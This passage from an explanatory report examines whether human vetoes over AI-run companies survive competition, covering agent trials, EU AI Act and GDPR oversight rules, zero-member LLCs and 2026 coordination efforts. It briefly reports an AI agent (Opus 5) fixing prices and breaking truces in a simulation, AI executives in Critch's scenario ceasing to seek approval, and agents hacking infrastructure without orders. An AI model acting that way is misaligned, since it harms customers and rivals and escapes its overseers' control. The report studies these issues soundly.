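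The agents might behave better with real money and real customers. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Lukas Petersson, the other founder of Andon Labs, argues that nobody has established whether AI models can reliably tell a simulation from the real world.

### Work for a company or a client

A company also needs people to write software, prepare accounts and deal with colleagues. In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Xu and colleagues gave AI agents 175 such tasks inside an imitation software company, with simulated colleagues they could consult. The best agent at the time completed 24% of the tasks on its own.

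The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Both scores are now out of date, because developers have since released much stronger models.

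A company is also more fragile than a list of separate tasks. If a project has 20 linked steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the project without an error only 36% of the time. If a person catches and corrects half of the errors, the figure rises to 60%. But if the agent improves to 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time alone, and the same person adds only one percentage point.

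People kept different parts of the work in each trial:

| Trial | What the AI system did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Office shops | Chose stock, suppliers and prices | Restocked, and helped with orders |
| Andon Market | Chose stock and prices, hired and scheduled staff | Signed the lease, employed the staff, worked in the shop |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Made every decision in a simulated business | Designed the market and set the goal |
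| TheAgentCompany | Carried out office tasks | Chose the tasks and wrote the tests |
| Remote Labor Index | Produced finished projects | Wrote the briefs and judged the results |

### What displacement would take besides skill

To displace companies with human managers, an automated company would have to beat rivals that use the same AI system but keep a person who can overrule it. None of these trials made that comparison. Vending-Bench would be a cheap place to start. Andon Labs could let people veto large orders and suspicious deals in half of the runs, then measure the extra profit from the vetoes and the time people spent on them.

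Automated companies would also need capital. A business that starts with $100,000 and reinvests a return of 20% a year needs about 38 years to reach $100 million. Growing faster than that requires outside investors, who can demand a veto as a condition of investing. But one investor willing to do without a veto could undermine such conditions by financing thousands of copies of a profitable automated business.

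Someone also has to be liable for the company's contracts. Three years' rent on Andon Market is $270,000, and the landlord has a claim on Andon Labs for it, not on Luna. (The section "Laws and agreements that bind every competitor" covers whether the law requires human directors.) The production web depends even more on contracts, because its members trade mainly with each other. A steel company that expected its customers to behave like Opus 5 would want payment in advance. The broken truces may exaggerate this problem, since no court would have enforced an agreement to fix prices. But automated companies that wanted to trade on credit would need courts or a substitute, which gives people leverage over the web that Critch's story covers only briefly.

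A company that spends less on management still needs customers. Andon Market's shop could have been empty even if Luna had cost nothing. If automation also puts many people out of work, companies that sell to the public will lose sales, as in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Automated companies could avoid this by selling to each other, but only once there were enough of them to supply most of what they needed.

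Liability gives owners a reason to keep a veto if they have a lot to lose. If an agent like Opus 5 fixed prices in a real market, the authorities would pursue the company that used it. An owner with $100 million in one company would have good reason to pay someone to watch the pricing. An investor who spread the same $100 million over a thousand automated companies would risk only $100,000 in each, and would have little reason to pay for that oversight unless the law could reach their other assets.

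## Laws and agreements that bind every competitor

A human veto no longer puts a firm at a disadvantage if every rival has to keep one too. If a law makes all retailers pay for reviewers, they may all grow more slowly, but their market shares stay the same. The market-access rule similarly holds all stockbrokers to a common requirement.

Such a rule can even leave the firms better off. In the race that Han and colleagues modelled, suppose that unsafe firms are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 50% chance of losing everything. If two safe firms earn 1 each, two unsafe firms earn an average of 0.75 each, so both would gain from a rule that required precautions. But a firm that broke the rule while its rival obeyed would earn an average of 1.5. Each firm therefore has a reason to cheat unless breaking the rule costs it at least 0.5 on average.

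Inspectors can easily check whether a firm still employs human reviewers, but it is much harder to check whether those reviewers read what they are given. A law that requires a human reviewer may therefore keep reviewers employed without ensuring that they exercise their veto. It can also preserve a veto that makes decisions worse, because no competitor could run the AI system without a reviewer and show that it did better.

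### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes a veto in unusual detail for a law. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses people for loans, and AI built into certain regulated products. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

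The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

These powers cover interruption and shutdown, but Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border agencies can be exempt from this rule. The Act therefore mostly doesn't require case-by-case approval, which is the most expensive form of veto and probably the first that competition would remove.

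The power to stop an AI system is useless if nobody dares to exercise it. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act contains much less about whether these people will want to intervene. An employer could train its reviewers well and still pay them by the number of cases they close. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

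The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. If a firm saves €700,000 a year by dropping its reviewers, a €15 million fine cancels the saving only if the firm has at least a 4.7% chance each year of having to pay it. The authorities might be able to make a fine that likely if the firm sacked its reviewers, but they would find it much harder if the reviewers stayed and approved everything.

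Nobody has had to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed were late, but it was also under pressure to make European firms more competitive. We will have to wait until at least 2028 for evidence on whether Article 14 keeps vetoes working.

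Even then, the law will cover only part of the economy. Zalando's prices and most computer code are not high-risk under the Act, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

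This kind of veto costs a bank little, because the bank has to pay a reviewer only when a customer objects. But it doesn't protect customers who don't object, so if few people contest a refusal, as the plaintiffs allege is the case with insurance denials, most mistakes will go uncorrected.

Under guidance from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The agency therefore couldn't escape Article 22 just because the lender formally made the final decision.

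The court was right to test for a nominal veto by looking at how much the score influenced the outcome. But the protection could weaken, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He considered it too broad. A 2026 state law targets dismissals decided by AI alone.

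Competition gives employers little reason to resist a human veto over dismissals. If a company dismisses 200 people a year, spending two hours reviewing each case would take 400 hours of a manager's time, or about a fifth of one full-time job. The greater danger is that the manager won't want to use the veto. If the company has already decided to cut 200 jobs, a manager who saves one worker may have to dismiss another instead.

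### Ben Green's study of human oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, or require their involvement to be "meaningful".

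Green compared what the policies expect of people with experiments on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't meet those expectations. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often do no better when given an explanation of the algorithm's advice.

He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the algorithm then harms someone, the official is likely to get the blame, although the agency's leaders chose the tool and a supplier built it.

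Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The studies in "Comparisons of human overrides with the machine alone" suggest how this might work. The child protection agency in Colorado could present the randomised trial of its tool, but the bail court would struggle to defend its system of human overrides, because most of its judges did worse than the algorithm. The court might then have to abolish either the judges' veto or the algorithm. Green's test depends on whether oversight works, so it won't always support keeping a person in charge.

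Green didn't measure what happened under each of the 41 policies, so his study doesn't show how often they failed. It also concerns governments, which can take months over a public review without losing customers. A company that had to do the same might fall behind, unless its rivals faced the same requirement.

### Companies with no people in them

Company law seems to offer a stronger guarantee, because it puts people at the top of the organisation. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be a human being. Britain requires each company to have at least one human director.

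These rules don't stop a company from becoming fully automated. Delaware requires the board to manage the business or direct its management, but the board can delegate most decisions. The boards in Critch's production web, which told their AI chief executives to stop asking for approval, could have had human directors throughout. The rules ensure that somebody has the legal power to dismiss the AI system, but not that this person knows what the system is doing.

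Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law may not require even that much. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost however they like. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), he describes how someone could leave a program in control of an LLC.

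A person sets up an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires it to do whatever a program decides and allows it to continue without members. She then withdraws. If the law recognises the result, the company can still own property, make contracts and go to court, but it has no human owner or manager.

The main legal objection is that many states dissolve an LLC after a period without members, typically 90 days. Bayern reads the model law behind many state statutes as letting the operating agreement override this. Matthew Scherer disputes that reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern and several colleagues have also suggested a workaround in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but neither has a human owner. No court appears to have ruled on such a company.

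Legislators could easily close the gap by requiring a human member. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), doubts that they will, because states and countries compete to attract company registrations. One permissive state would be enough to keep the gap open, since companies registered there can usually do business in other states.

Another objection is commercial, and it seems more important for competition. The founder of a memberless company gives up her claim to its profits, and investors can't buy shares in it without becoming members. Most people who own a profitable automated business would rather keep it. A company with one human owner who never interferes could act just as fast and would raise money much more easily. Bayern's company would mostly appeal to someone who cared more about the program's aims than about profit, or who wanted to avoid liability.

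### Firms that move and governments that fear losing

Whether a firm can escape a law by moving depends on what makes the law apply to it. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a high-risk system in the EU, and to foreign firms if people in the EU use the system's output. A company that moved from Paris to Texas would still have to comply when it served French customers. Company law is much easier to avoid, because it generally depends on where a company is registered.

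A law that applies to every firm selling in a region still slows the growth of local firms more. Suppose a required veto lowers sales growth in the EU by 2 percentage points and has no effect elsewhere. A firm that sells only in the EU loses 2 points of growth, while a foreign firm that makes a quarter of its sales there loses half a point. The foreign firm can't undercut the local one inside the EU, but it can use its faster growth elsewhere to pay for research. European governments therefore have a reason to worry about strict rules even if every seller obeys them.

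In the United States, the worry is mostly about China. In May, President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies because he disliked the draft. He told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead (Fortune, 2026), and later signed an order without a ceremony. In September he said there would probably be no second place in the race, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

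If both governments believe that, their rivalry resembles the race to build the first powerful AI that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which hostility between the teams makes each take fewer precautions. But a large lead can have the opposite effect, because the leader can take precautions without falling behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump has more freedom to discuss AI risks with China because he is confident in the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

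### Four attempts to coordinate in 2026

The developers' pauses in 2026 were decisions by single companies. In the same months, employees, executives and governments tried to get several competitors to act together.

| Initiative | Who is bound | What outsiders check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises to admit evaluators | Whether a company follows its safety practices | The evaluators report it |
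| White House accord, September | Six companies, by a voluntary promise | Whether each company's controls work | No penalty in the accord |
| US–China dialogue, September | Two governments, which agreed to talk | Nothing | No announced consequence |

"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter published on 28 July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

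The letter asks only for the ability to slow down if necessary, which is much less than a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, so the limited request makes sense. Each might be willing to stop if it could see that the others had stopped, but at present it can't. By early December, no government appeared to have launched the effort the letter requested.

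Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, offered a more concrete plan. Its first step is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. They could find out, for example, whether OpenAI's staff pause a suspicious training run within 30 minutes, but the plan gives them no power to pause it themselves.

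Anthropic committed to this step alone. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei admits that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a pact to keep human vetoes could look like a cartel. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be hard to verify.

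Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed slowing down. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. That is a good reason for someone else to write the limits, but it doesn't make them less useful.

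Amodei also believes that competition can promote safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. The tactic is also likely to work better for published policies than for vetoes, since a job applicant can't see how carefully a rival's reviewers check anything.

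The November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had begun working with by then. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and include measures to pace AI development. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override state rules. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, but it was still a proposal.

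The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but requires less of them. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised to monitor their models, have an internal team test the monitoring, hire an external auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

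None of these promises specifically requires a person who can stop a model. The companies must fix any problems they find, which might mean stopping a model, but the accord leaves that decision to them. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company under competitive pressure could therefore choose an undemanding auditor.

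Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke its public promise. That would give a voluntary agreement some legal force, though it would be hard to show that a company had broken a vague promise.

On 3 December the accord's signatories agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

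None of this binds developers in China. On 25 September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure without orders, since the other country might otherwise mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But it would help only after people had failed to stop the agents.

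Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. The White House had not published its own account by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

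Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. This could slow Chinese developers without any agreement, and a larger lead might make it easier for American companies to be cautious. The restrictions also give China a reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to hold it back. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times had already dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

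Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the near future. Under such a treaty, each country would need a way to check whether the other was holding back, the kind of tool the employees had asked for in July. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
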